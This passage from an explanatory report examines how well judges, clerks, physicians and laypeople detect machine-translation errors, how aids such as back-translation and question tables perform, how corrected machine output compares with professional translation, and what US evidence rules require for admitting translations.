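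Reviewing the recording afterwards should catch the most errors, since the reviewer can stop and replay any sentence. Software may help. In *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026) used ChatGPT-4o to assess transcripts of 40 English-to-Polish interpretations, and the model occasionally found errors that human assessors had overlooked. A later review cannot recover the questions a lawyer would have asked if the answer had been interpreted correctly, but if it takes place before the judgment, the court can call the witness back. The court would need to record the witness and the machine's voice on separate tracks and keep every version of the captions with timestamps, including lines that the system later replaced.

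## Can a judge or lawyer who does not know the language spot an error?

Judges and lawyers who know only the language of the output can usually spot an error only when it produces nonsense or contradicts something else in the case. They cannot compare the output with the original, so a plausible wrong sentence looks the same to them as a right one. Some software can help court staff check a notice they are sending out in a language they do not know, though they will still miss errors. There is much less evidence that such software helps a judge who is reading or hearing translated testimony.

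### Why careful reading is not enough

Each row below shows a correct translation and a wrong one that differs from it only in a negation or a date.

| Spanish original | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| "El inquilino no pagó en marzo" | "The tenant did not pay in March" | "The tenant paid in March" |
| "Recibí la carta el 3 de junio" | "I received the letter on 3 June" | "I received the letter on 13 June" |

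Even a careful reader who sees only the last column has no reason to doubt either sentence. Likewise, "I saw him that night" is a correct translation of "Yo lo vi esa noche" but a wrong translation of "No lo vi esa noche", and a judge who has only the English cannot tell which one the witness said.

Judges normally have other information, such as phone records, earlier statements and other witnesses. A lawyer who has prepared a witness will be surprised if she says the opposite of what she said before. But a contradiction does not show whether the witness or the machine caused it. According to press reports, the judge in the Pashto-speaking refugee's case rejected her claim after noticing that her two accounts clashed.

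Blaming the witness may even be the reasonable conclusion. Suppose witnesses really do contradict themselves in one answer out of 20, while the machine creates a false contradiction in one out of 200. The probability that a given contradiction comes from the machine is then

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.05) ≈ 9%

A judge who always blamed the witness for a contradiction would be right about ten times out of eleven. If the machine improved to one false contradiction in 2,000 answers, the probability that it had caused a given contradiction would fall to about 1%. Fewer witnesses would be harmed by these errors, but each would find it harder to persuade a judge that the machine had made the error.

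Nonsense is easier to notice, though people do not always realize that the machine produced it. When the California app's translation for a clerk read "I have an IUD", the clerk asked what paperwork the person wanted.

### What museum visitors noticed

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., noticed translation errors. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. Visitors read short Spanish messages next to English translations, rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and chose which of two pictures matched the place in the message. After each choice, they learned whether it was right.

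Everyone saw four translated messages. The first and last were correct, and the middle two contained errors that the researchers had selected or provoked. One group got awkward English that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Another got a harmless change of meaning.

For the remaining visitors, the changed meaning pointed to the wrong picture. In one case, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of sticky notes.

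| Visitors' knowledge of Spanish | Number | Noticed awkward English | Noticed a changed meaning | Chose worse when the translation was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |

"Noticed" here means that the group rated such translations significantly lower than correct ones. In the statistical model, a misleading translation multiplied the odds of choosing the right picture by about 0.11 (e^(−2.18)). Someone who would otherwise choose correctly nine times out of ten would do so only about half the time, no better than guessing between two pictures. The size of the drop varied with people's Spanish, so this is only a rough guide. Visitors were not detectably less confident when the translation was wrong.

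English speakers had spotted the awkward English in a pre-test, so it is surprising that people with no Spanish did not mark it down. They may have assumed that the Spanish was odd too. But only about 21 of them would have seen the awkward English, too few to rule out a real effect.

The people who knew some Spanish probably most resemble many lawyers and court staff in the United States. They noticed awkward phrases but not changes of meaning, even with the Spanish in front of them. A lawyer who remembers some Spanish from school may therefore correct an awkward phrase, feel reassured, and miss a statement whose meaning has been reversed.

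An earlier pilot study, *Fluency over adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), found that awkward output reduced people's trust in machine translation more than wrong meanings did. Machine output was more awkward then, but the museum study found a similar pattern. Its visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again at 2.81 out of 5 after awkward English, 2.90 after misleading translations and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning.

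These differences are small, but the misleading translations probably reduced trust only because visitors found out they had chosen the wrong picture. Those visitors were also more likely to report comparing the two languages, although comparing did not help people whose Spanish was weak. A judge who relies on a mistranslated sentence will rarely learn of the error, so she has less reason to become more careful.

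A museum game with little at stake is a weak model of a trial. Judges may read more critically than museum visitors, but Xiao and colleagues think people who volunteer for a language study may also be unusually careful. A judge listening to machine interpreting doesn't even have the Spanish on a screen. None of the experiments described in this section tested judges, jurors or lawyers.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

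A clerk who sends out a hearing notice in Spanish at least knows what the English version says, as does a physician who gives a patient translated instructions. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 English-speaking physicians who knew no Chinese to judge Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient and said how confident they were. Three bilingual physicians had already agreed on how risky each translation was.

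The physicians first judged all the sentences without help, then again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a label from quality estimation software, which rated the translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or missing significant parts. For the other 35, Google Translate turned the Chinese back into English (a back-translation) so that they could compare it with the original.

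The table shows the percentage of physicians who made the right decision on the seven sentences for which the paper gives separate results.

| Sentence | Risk of the Chinese translation | With back-translation | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has epilepsy and should resume certain drugs | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Take two antibiotics at the stated doses | High | 94 | 53 |
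| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| A vasovagal response caused the fainting | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Do not drink or drive while taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71 | 43 |
| Avoid aspirin and similar painkillers | Mild | 31 | 23 |

For the six sentences with at least a moderate risk, the averages are 87% with back-translation and 46% with quality labels. The labels did badly because the software overrated many translations. Of the nine translations in the whole set with at least a moderate risk, it labelled two as consistent and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave only two the lowest label.

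Yet quality labels improved the physicians' overall score more than back-translation did. The score rewarded confident right decisions and penalized confident wrong ones. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels but did not change significantly with back-translation (7.9 to 8.6). The labels helped physicians accept good translations, while back-translation helped them reject bad ones.

For a court, rejecting a bad translation usually matters more than accepting a good one. If a clerk rejects a good notice, a translator has to look at it and the recipient waits longer, but if she accepts a bad one, the recipient may miss a hearing. A court should therefore be wary of a tool that makes staff more accurate on average by encouraging them to approve more translations.

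The physicians preferred the labels, rating their confidence at 2.6 out of 5 with the labels and 1.6 with back-translation. But their preference was a poor guide to which aid caught serious errors, just as the translators had misjudged how much highlights helped them.

The rate would probably be lower than 87% in everyday use. The researchers chose sentences that were likely to go wrong, and nearly a third of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk. In an earlier study they cite, errors that could cause clinically significant harm appeared in 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese and 2% of those it translated into Spanish. Clerks who see a dangerous error only once in fifty sentences, or less often, may compare the texts less closely, much as people searching images miss more targets when the targets are rare.

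### How back-translation misleads

Back-translation involves two translations, one in each direction. The second can hide a mistake in the first or add a new one. These invented examples show how each could happen with a court notice.

| | English original | Spanish translation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden error | "You are charged with battery" | "Se le acusa de batería" | "You are charged with battery" |
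| False alarm | "The court entered judgment against you for $500" | "El tribunal dictó sentencia en su contra por $500" | "The court sentenced you to pay $500" |

In Spanish, "batería" normally means an electrical battery or a drum kit, so the first translation does not tell the defendant that he is accused of hitting someone. The clerk cannot see the problem because the back-translation matches the original English word, "battery", which can mean either the electrical device or the offense. Back-translation can also hide bad grammar by turning broken Spanish into smooth English.

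The second Spanish sentence is correct. "Sentencia" can mean either a civil judgment or a criminal sentence, and the return translation used the wrong meaning. A clerk who read it would reasonably worry that the notice threatened the tenant with a criminal penalty, and might replace the correct wording with something worse.

People also tend to find back-translation reassuring. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write requests for web forms in Czech or Estonian, which almost none of them knew. They typed in English, saw the machine translation and could reword their English until they were satisfied. For some requests, they also saw a back-translation. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations.

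With back-translation, people's confidence was about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale, but the quality of the final translations did not improve significantly. Across all the requests, the correlation between confidence and translation quality was only 0.14, which means confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in quality. A clerk's confidence in a translation into a language she doesn't read is therefore very weak evidence that it is right.

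The back-translation did sometimes help people repair an error. One person wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation used the word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. But when another person changed "has expired" to "is out of date" in a question about an ID card, the Czech got worse, suggesting that the card had become obsolete.

This study tested systems from before large language models were commonly used for translation. It also measured the quality of ordinary requests, while the study of physicians measured whether people withheld dangerous sentences. Back-translation could help people catch the worst errors even if it does little for average quality.

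### Questions, explanations and highlights

A newer method, *AskQE* (2025), by Ki, Duh and Carpuat, breaks the comparison into questions. A language model writes questions about the original text and answers each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translated output. If a notice says, "You do not have to leave before 3 June," and the Spanish version leaves out the "not", one question might be "Does the tenant have to leave before 3 June?" The answer is "No" from the original and "Yes" from the back-translation, so the clerk can see that something is wrong and what it concerns.

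This only works if the software asks about the part that is wrong. It also relies on a back-translation, so it can miss the same errors that back-translation misses. If a clerk's table includes the question "What is the charge?", the answers from the original and the back-translation will both be "battery".

The same researchers compared this method with other aids in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). Seventy-three English speakers with little or no Spanish saw 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. Half the translations were good, and half had planted errors that bilingual annotators thought serious enough to need review. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person, first without help and then with one of four aids.

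| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Changed a right decision to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights on the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Guessing would have scored 50%. All the aids except the highlights improved people's decisions significantly. The highlights came from xCOMET, the program used in the experiments with professional translators. Marking a Spanish word is not much use to someone who cannot read it. The question tables did significantly better than the highlights and the explanations, but the gap between the tables and back-translation could be due to chance.

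Written explanations from a language model were the most likely to lead people to abandon a right answer. Participants still found them as helpful as back-translations and question tables, and trusted them about as much. An explanation of why a translation is accurate may persuade people because it is fluent, just as the translation itself may. The explanations came from Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. However, people could also be less willing to disagree with a more accurate checker when it is wrong.

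In most groups, people were better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones. As a rough example for a court, suppose that staff with a question table catch 70% of dangerous sentences and correctly approve 80% of the others. The average of these is 75%, close to the result for question tables. If 2% of sentences are dangerous, as in the older study of Spanish medical instructions, then 20 sentences in every 1,000 are dangerous and the results would be as follows.

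| | Sent to a translator | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dangerous sentences | 14 | 6 |
| 980 other sentences | 196 | 784 |

The translator would review 210 sentences instead of 1,000, which would save considerable time in an office with few translators. But six dangerous sentences would go out before any qualified person had seen them. Such a check might be acceptable for deciding which general information pages a translator should see first. If a court used it for a restraining order, it would save translators' time but accept errors they might have caught.

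### When the judge receives the translation

All these people could read the original. A judge who knows no Spanish can read only the English translation of Spanish testimony, so a back-translation would give her a second Spanish text that she can't read. Ki and colleagues make the same point when discussing the limits of their study, and they suggest ways to adapt the other aids, which they did not test. Highlights would mark the English words the judge is reading, explanations would be in English, and the question tables would draw on a second machine translation of the original.

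Highlights might work better for this judge than for the people in the experiment, since she could read the marked words and ask the witness about them. A language model could also compare the Spanish with the English and flag the negative in the Spanish. The judge would then have two conflicting machine outputs and no way to choose between them, but she would know she needed a qualified interpreter.

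A judge or lawyer learns less when an automated checker flags no error than when it flags one, because the checker may make the same mistake as the translation system, especially if both use the same or similar models. For speech, the checker would also need the audio, because comparing a faulty transcript with its translation cannot reveal a misheard word.

### Judges who know the language

Some judges know the witness's language and can compare the interpretation with what the witness said. Mbuyiseli Madlanga, a former Constitutional Court justice, chairs South Africa's Madlanga Commission, an inquiry into corruption and political interference in the criminal justice system (SAnews, *Madlanga Commission marks one year since first hearings*, 2026). He reportedly corrected interpretation from isiZulu during the testimony of a police sergeant, Fannie Nkosi. Nkosi did testify in March 2026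 (Goba, *Gauteng cop Sergeant Fannie Nkosi accused of lying at the Madlanga Commission*, 2026), but the correction is unconfirmed, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

A judge with this ability could catch "I saw him" the moment she heard it and ask the witness to repeat the answer. This would take no extra staff and could work just as well with a machine. But she also has to follow the argument, rule on objections and take notes, so she would probably miss more than an interpreter whose only job was to listen.

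A South African judgment published by SAFLII, an online law library, shows how many errors a later expert review can find. When a postponed criminal trial resumed before a new magistrate in July 2003, the court received a chief interpreter's report on the human interpreter's earlier work. The chief interpreter had identified 25 instances of "erratic interpretation" between English and Zulu and said he could point to many more. He blamed the interpreter's poor command of both languages. A senior interpreter from the Department of Justice filed a separate 19-page report on errors throughout the record.

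A judge's knowledge of the language can also create a problem for the parties and an appeal court. In an Eswatini case published by EswatiniLII, a judicial officer argued that an officer who understands the witness's language will record the evidence in his own words, even when an interpreter is working. The written record then contains the judge's translation. A party who disagrees with it has to challenge the person deciding the case, and an appeal court that reads only English can't tell whether the judge understood the witness correctly.

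Partial knowledge is more dangerous, because the museum visitors who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but missed changes of meaning. Bilingual jurors are not a dependable check either, because American judges commonly instruct them to follow the official English version even if they think it is wrong.

### What the affected party can notice

Like a judge reading translated testimony, a person who receives a translated notice usually cannot tell when the translation is wrong. If the English says 3 June and her Spanish version says 13 June, nothing on the page will make her suspicious, and she may find out only after she has missed the hearing. Printing the English and the Spanish side by side would let her compare dates, amounts and names without knowing English, but it would not help her notice that the translation had left out a "not".

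A witness whose testimony is interpreted knows what she meant but often can't understand what the court heard. If she knows a little of the court's language, she may notice a wrong word and tell her lawyer. In other cases, the first sign of an error is a question that makes no sense, such as "How far away was he?" after she has denied seeing anyone.

Complaints from the defence can have an effect, at least with human interpreters. Goba (2025), in *New Oshiwambo court interpreter requested for Phala Phala burglary trial*, describes a South African trial in which all three accused spoke Oshiwambo, a Namibian language, as their mother tongue. The defence complained about the interpreter, the magistrate was also unhappy, and the court hired a new one, whom one defence lawyer called "worse". The dispute shows that people can notice poor interpreting and still have trouble getting anything better,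 particularly in a language with few interpreters.

Unlike the judge, a Spanish-speaking witness can read Spanish and knows what she said, so a court using a machine could make better use of her knowledge by letting her check its output. Before anyone hears the English, a screen could show her the Spanish transcript and a translation of the English back into Spanish. If she said "No lo vi" ("I didn't see it") and the transcript read "Yo lo vi" ("I saw it"), she could correct it at once.

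The transcript would help most with systems whose errors come mainly from speech recognition. The back-translation might expose some translation errors, but it could also hide others or make the witness confident in a bad translation. Someone who can't read, like the Brazilian man who dictated his asylum papers, would need both versions read aloud, which would roughly triple the time each answer takes. A frightened witness might also press "yes" to get the hearing over with.

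## Is checked machine output as accurate as a human's own work?

When a professional corrects a machine translation of a short document, the result seems to be about as good as a professional's own translation, and it takes less time. The best evidence comes from ratings of hospital instructions, not from counts of serious errors in court papers. Nobody seems to have compared corrected machine interpreting with a human interpreter.

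The experiments with planted errors showed that translators miss many serious errors in machine output. Whether they miss too many depends on what the court would use instead. A qualified human working alone also makes errors, and an unqualified bilingual, such as a relative or a clerk, probably makes more. Some people would otherwise get no help, or would wait weeks for it.

### What interpreters get wrong in court

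Courts hold human interpreters to a strict standard. In their guidance, the Delaware Courts expect an interpreter to "retain every single element of information" in a witness's answer, along with the pauses, hedges, self-corrections and hesitations. Under this standard, an interpreter who turns "Well, I think he, uh, he left" into "I think he left" has made an error.

Much of the research on court interpreters concerns changes like this. Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom* draws on more than 100 hours of recordings from Spanish–English proceedings in American courts, and on tests of how mock jurors reacted to interpreted testimony. Interpreters sometimes add politeness, for example by translating "No" as "No, sir". According to The Open University, mock jurors thought better of witnesses who said "sir" or "ma'am", and of those whose interpreted answers were more formal than the Spanish.

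Sandra Hale, a linguist in Australia, counted the hesitations, repetitions and hedges in witnesses' answers and in the interpreters' versions. The interpreters left many of them out when interpreting into English, according to *Forensic Ling/Discourse*, LINGUIST List's review of her 2004 book. These omissions may make a nervous witness sound more confident.

These changes can affect whether a jury believes a witness, but few would turn "I did not see him" into "I saw him". The number of lost hesitations therefore can't be compared with the number of major distortions a machine makes. A synthetic voice that reads every answer in the same even tone would also rate poorly under the Delaware standard.

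In *Interpreter performance in police interviews* (2018), Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk report an experiment in Sydney, with funding from the FBI, that compared trained interpreters with untrained bilinguals. According to Goodman-Delahunty's *Interpreting in Interrogations and in Court* (2019), actors played a police interviewer and a Spanish-speaking suspect in a drug case, following a script of 60 questions and answers. One hundred people interpreted it, and 45% of them had formal training.

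The researchers marked each performance out of 100. Accuracy of content was worth only 30 points, and the other 70 covered style, rapport, legal terms, professional conduct, handling of the conversation and command of the languages. An interpreter with half marks for content and full marks for everything else would have scored 85.

Trained interpreters made far fewer errors and omissions than untrained ones, a difference of 1.98 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen trained interpreter would make fewer than a randomly chosen untrained one about 92% of the time. Training also changed how interpreters saw their job, with 89% of the trained group thinking they should stay neutral and report everything said, compared with 57% of the untrained group. Some other studies have found little difference between the groups, but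 Goodman-Delahunty points out that several tested only six to eleven interpreters and some did not take training into account.

### Errors in hospital interpreting

Research in hospitals comes closer to counting consequential errors. Glenn Flores and his colleagues analysed audiotapes of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had professional interpreters, 27 had ad hoc interpreters such as relatives or untrained staff, and ten had no interpreter. Flores reports in Physician's Weekly that the team found 1,884 errors, and that 18% of them, such as confusing tablespoons of medicine with teaspoons, could have had clinical consequences. That is an average of about 33 errors per visit, six of them potentially harmful.

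*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of the literature, reports that 12% of errors by professional interpreters had potential consequences, compared with 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% where there was no interpreter. According to KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*, the share was 2% for professionals with at least 100 hours of training and 12% for those with less. Because the figure for all professionals was also 12%, the well-trained group can have made only a small part of the errors, so the 2% rests on little data.

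All these percentages are shares of errors, which can be misleading. Suppose one interpreter makes 10 errors in a visit, two of them dangerous, and another makes 60, six of them dangerous. The first has a higher share of dangerous errors, 20% compared with 10%, but makes a third as many. The figures also don't show that a family is as well off with no interpreter as with a bilingual cousin.

The share of errors that matter also varies widely between studies. In an earlier study by Flores and colleagues of 13 visits, 63% of errors had potential consequences, according to the review *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*. One interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, another emergency department study, raters judged about half of all errors important.

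| Research | What counted as an error | How the result is expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Hale's study of court testimony | Lost hesitations, hedges and other changes of style | Number of features kept or dropped |
| Sydney police interviews | Faults in content, style, rapport and conduct | Weighted mark out of 100 |
| Flores and colleagues (2012) | Departures from what the speaker said | Share of errors that could cause harm |
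| Ding's comparison with machines | Major and minor changes or losses of meaning | Major errors plus a fifth of minor ones |

Only Ding's study rates humans and machines on the same scale, and no human corrected the machine output in that study. None of this research measures how many consequential errors a certified interpreter makes in an hour of testimony, which is the figure a court would most like to have.

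### Corrected drafts and fresh translations

Written translation allows a fairer comparison, because researchers can put the same text through each method. *A translation robot for each translator?* (Daems, 2016) compared post-editing with translation from scratch by students and professionals working from English into Dutch. Post-editing was faster, and the overall quality was about the same. The post-edited texts kept the meaning slightly better but read slightly less well.

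*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, tested 11 ways of producing a translation. Each started with a human or machine draft, which was then edited by a person, by a language model or not at all. Expert raters marked the errors, and a formula turned these into a score; lower scores are better. The table shows the results when human linguists edited English–German drafts.

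| First draft | Score before editing | Score after editing | Net change in major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | 3.79 | 3.53 | −2.7% |
| Leading machine in a 2023 competition | 3.30 | 2.98 | −4.3% |
| Middling machine in the same competition | 6.45 | 3.83 | −41.3% |

Edited output from the leading machine translation system scored better than a professional's translation, even when a second person had edited the professional's work. From Chinese into English, the edited machine draft scored 1.87 and the unedited professional translation 2.05 (lower is better). The case for post-editing is therefore good on overall quality.

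The last column, however, shows that human editing barely reduced the number of major errors when the machine draft was already good, although the share of passages with no errors rose from 33.5% to 45.7%. The editors seem to have corrected many minor errors but either left most of the major ones or introduced about as many as they removed. That kind of review would do little to help a court avoid consequential errors.

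But revising the human draft would have helped just as little. Editors changed only about 35% of the German passages translated by a human, compared with 68% of those translated by the leading machine, even though the machine's version scored better. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human work because its patterns are familiar to them. By contrast, a language model cut major errors by 27.8% when it edited the human draft but increased them by 8.5% when it edited the machine's.

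The quality of professional human translation also varied widely. The competition's human translation scored 2.80 in German, much better than the one the researchers commissioned. In the Chinese–English test, the competition's translation scored 5.63, the worst of all 11 methods and worse than the middling machine's unedited output. A machine will therefore do well in a court's comparison if the human translator is careless.

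The study used general texts, and its systems date from 2023, so today's systems would probably make fewer errors before human editing. Its often-quoted finding that post-editing gives top quality at 60% of the cost relies on an assumed cost based on industry practice. The researchers kept their actual costs confidential.

### Hospital instructions in three versions

The closest comparison to the one a court needs comes from a children's hospital in Boston. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of translating 20 texts, averaging about 75 words, that doctors had written for families going home. Each text was translated into six languages by ChatGPT-4o alone, by ChatGPT-4o with corrections from a professional linguist, and by another professional from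 scratch. Then 42 linguists, clinicians and family members rated the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| Language | Uncorrected output compared with professional | Corrected output compared with professional, overall quality | Minutes to correct | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |
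| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

Raters preferred the corrected machine translation 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4%. Correcting a text took 7.1 minutes on average, while translating it took 16.8.

ChatGPT did badly in both Armenian and Somali. The Armenian linguists spent nearly as long on corrections as on a fresh translation, and the result was better than the professional version. In Somali, corrections took under four minutes, and the linguists among the raters found the corrected texts less complete and less fluent than the professional ones. The Somali texts may have needed a slower review. However, the Arabic corrections were just as quick and the results matched the professional standard, so the gap between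 the Armenian and Somali results may only reflect differences between individual linguists.

The raters graded the risk of clinical harm from 1 to 5 but didn't count dangerous errors. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, counted how many sections of each translation had dangerous errors. They divided 34 instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections and compared professional translations with those from a Microsoft system. Translators who didn't know which translations were professional marked each section that had an error likely to harm the patient or to impair or delay care. In one section, "changes in sensation" after surgery had become "changes in poetry".

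Nobody corrected the machine output in this study. It is still possible to work out how good a reviewer would have to be. If a share *m* of machine sections and a share *h* of professional sections contain a serious error, and the reviewer fully repairs a share *d* of the faulty machine sections without damaging any others, the checked output is at least as good as the professional's when

m(1 − d) ≤ h, or d ≥ 1 − h/m

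| Language | Machine sections with a serious error | Professional sections with a serious error | Share the reviewer must repair to match the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 67% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 86% |

In the experiments with planted errors, professionals working without highlights corrected 44% to 62.5% of the errors. If reviewers corrected 62.5% of the machine's errors, its Chinese output would just match the professional translations, and its Vietnamese output would come close. Somali would still have serious errors in about 34% of sections, nearly three times the professional rate. In Spanish, any competent check would make the machine translation safer than the professional one, unless a second person also reviewed the professional's work.

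This estimate is probably too high for the Somali output. When nine sections out of ten are wrong, the reviewer knows to distrust the draft and may retranslate most of it. Brewster and colleagues' Somali raters found the corrected texts about as good overall as the professional ones, which would be surprising if a third of them were still dangerous. On the other hand, the reviewer has to correct every error in a section, and reviewers sometimes introduce errors into text that was right.

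The professionals also made at least one serious error in 20 of the 34 complete instructions in Chinese, 13 in Vietnamese, 11 in Somali and four in Spanish. The machine made such errors in eight of the Spanish instructions, twice as many as the professionals, but with only 34 documents the difference could be due to chance.

Other hospital studies report better results for machine translation. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency instructions and found at least 90% of sentences accurate in Spanish and Chinese, with weaker results in Russian. They put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found nothing harmful in any Vietnamese translation from three tools. ChatGPT-4 also produced nothing harmful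 in Albanian or Portuguese, but Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in both languages.

Those results are hard to reconcile with serious errors in 52% of Chinese sections and 41% of Vietnamese ones. Part of the explanation may be that the Seattle hospital chose a conventional translation system over a language model because it feared invented content. The sections were also longer than single sentences, and the definition of a serious error included anything that might delay care. Wu and colleagues had only four short texts, judged by one translator per language. A court therefore shouldn't assume that a hospital's error rate applies to its own work, even for the same language.

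All these machines date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models probably do better, but researchers still recommend review. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists corrected DeepL's English translations of 310 German radiology reports from 2025. The study concluded that such translations still need an expert. German and English are among the languages that machines handle best.

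### When nobody is available

The case for machines is strongest where no human interpreter or translator is available. Austin (2026), in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. In England and Wales, interpreting failures led courts to adjourn more than 2,600 trials between 2011 and 2015, according to Justice Ministry figures that Goodman-Delahunty cites. Hospitals can sometimes get a written translation in 90 to 120 minutes, but it more often takes days, according to Martos and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it.

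Suppose a court sends 1,000 hearing notices in English to people who can't read English, and 200 of them miss the hearing because they can't find anyone to translate the notice in time. If the court sends machine translations instead and 2% have the wrong date, about 20 people miss the hearing. Even unchecked translations do far less harm in this example than no translation, and a reviewer who catches half of the wrong dates would reduce the number to about ten. Insisting on a fresh professional translation would be a mistake if the court can't get one before the hearing.

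Waiting for an interpreter also causes problems in the courtroom. In March 2026, a judge in Yolo County, California, needed a Malayalam interpreter for a man whose case had already lasted nearly six years. Davis Vanguard's *Court Watch* (2026) reports that the judge asked a Punjabi interpreter, who was there for another case and also spoke Hindi and Urdu, to see whether the man understood her. He did not. The prosecutor objected to a further delay because the victim wanted the case resolved, and said that the man had once testified in English. With no Malayalam interpreter, the judge put off setting a trial date for two weeks.

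A machine might well have been good enough for agreeing on a date, but the same hearing illustrates the main argument against using one for anything more serious. Everyone in the room knew that the interpreter was missing. The defence lawyer could argue that a speaker of a similar language would not do, and the judge could see that the two sides were not communicating. If a machine had turned the man's Malayalam into fluent but wrong English, the hearing would have gone ahead, because neither the lawyer nor the judge would have had a reason to stop it.

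The 20 people with the wrong date are in a similar position. Unlike people who receive a notice in English, they have no reason to ask a neighbour for help. The court will treat them as having ignored the notice.

Human interpreters' errors can also stay hidden, as in the South African criminal trial, where they went unnoticed until a chief interpreter reviewed the record. The harm of having no translation isn't always visible either, since a tenant who never responds to an English form doesn't appear in court to complain. The visibility argument is therefore strongest for hearings, where the court can see that it has no interpreter and can postpone. For documents, it is mainly a reason to have someone check the machine's output before sending it.

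A more serious weakness in the case for machines is that they may do worst in the languages where interpreters are hardest to find. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) examines Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of the Horn of Africa with few human translators and poor machine translation. A court that needs help in such a language has few people to check output that contains more errors. By contrast, courts have the most translators for Spanish, the language in which machines come closest to professionals.

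Savings on Spanish documents, like those Orange County reports, can't directly relieve a shortage in Somali, because a Spanish translator can't take over the Somali work, but the money saved could help pay for that work. Austin lists low pay among the reasons Cook County struggles to recruit and keep interpreters. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports in *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’* that San Francisco court interpreters planned a walkout on 16 October 2026, complaining that they earn far less than interpreters in federal courts. Where pay is the problem, long waits for an interpreter result partly from the court system's own budget, and higher wages might shorten them without any machine.

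## What must be shown before a machine translation is admitted in evidence?

A judge can exclude an accurate translation if the party offering it cannot show that it is accurate. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, contain no special test for machine translation, so judges apply rules written for interpreters, experts and computer records. The proof required under those rules depends on how the machine became involved in the case.

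| Use of the machine | What the court asks | Who can answer questions about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A party offers a foreign-language document in translation | Is the document genuine, and does the English match it? | The translator who certified the English, and any translator the other side hires |
| Police talked to someone through an app before the trial | What did each person say, what did the app show them, and did they understand it? | An interpreter who has studied a recording, if there is one |
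| The court hears a witness through a machine | Is the interpreter qualified and under oath? | A human interpreter could answer at once; for software, there is at most an operator or an engineer |

### Documents and the people who certify them

Under Rule 604, an interpreter must be qualified and must swear or affirm to make a true translation. Under Rule 702, a party calling an expert witness must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. Federal courts commonly expect people who translate documents to meet much the same requirements, usually in a written declaration.

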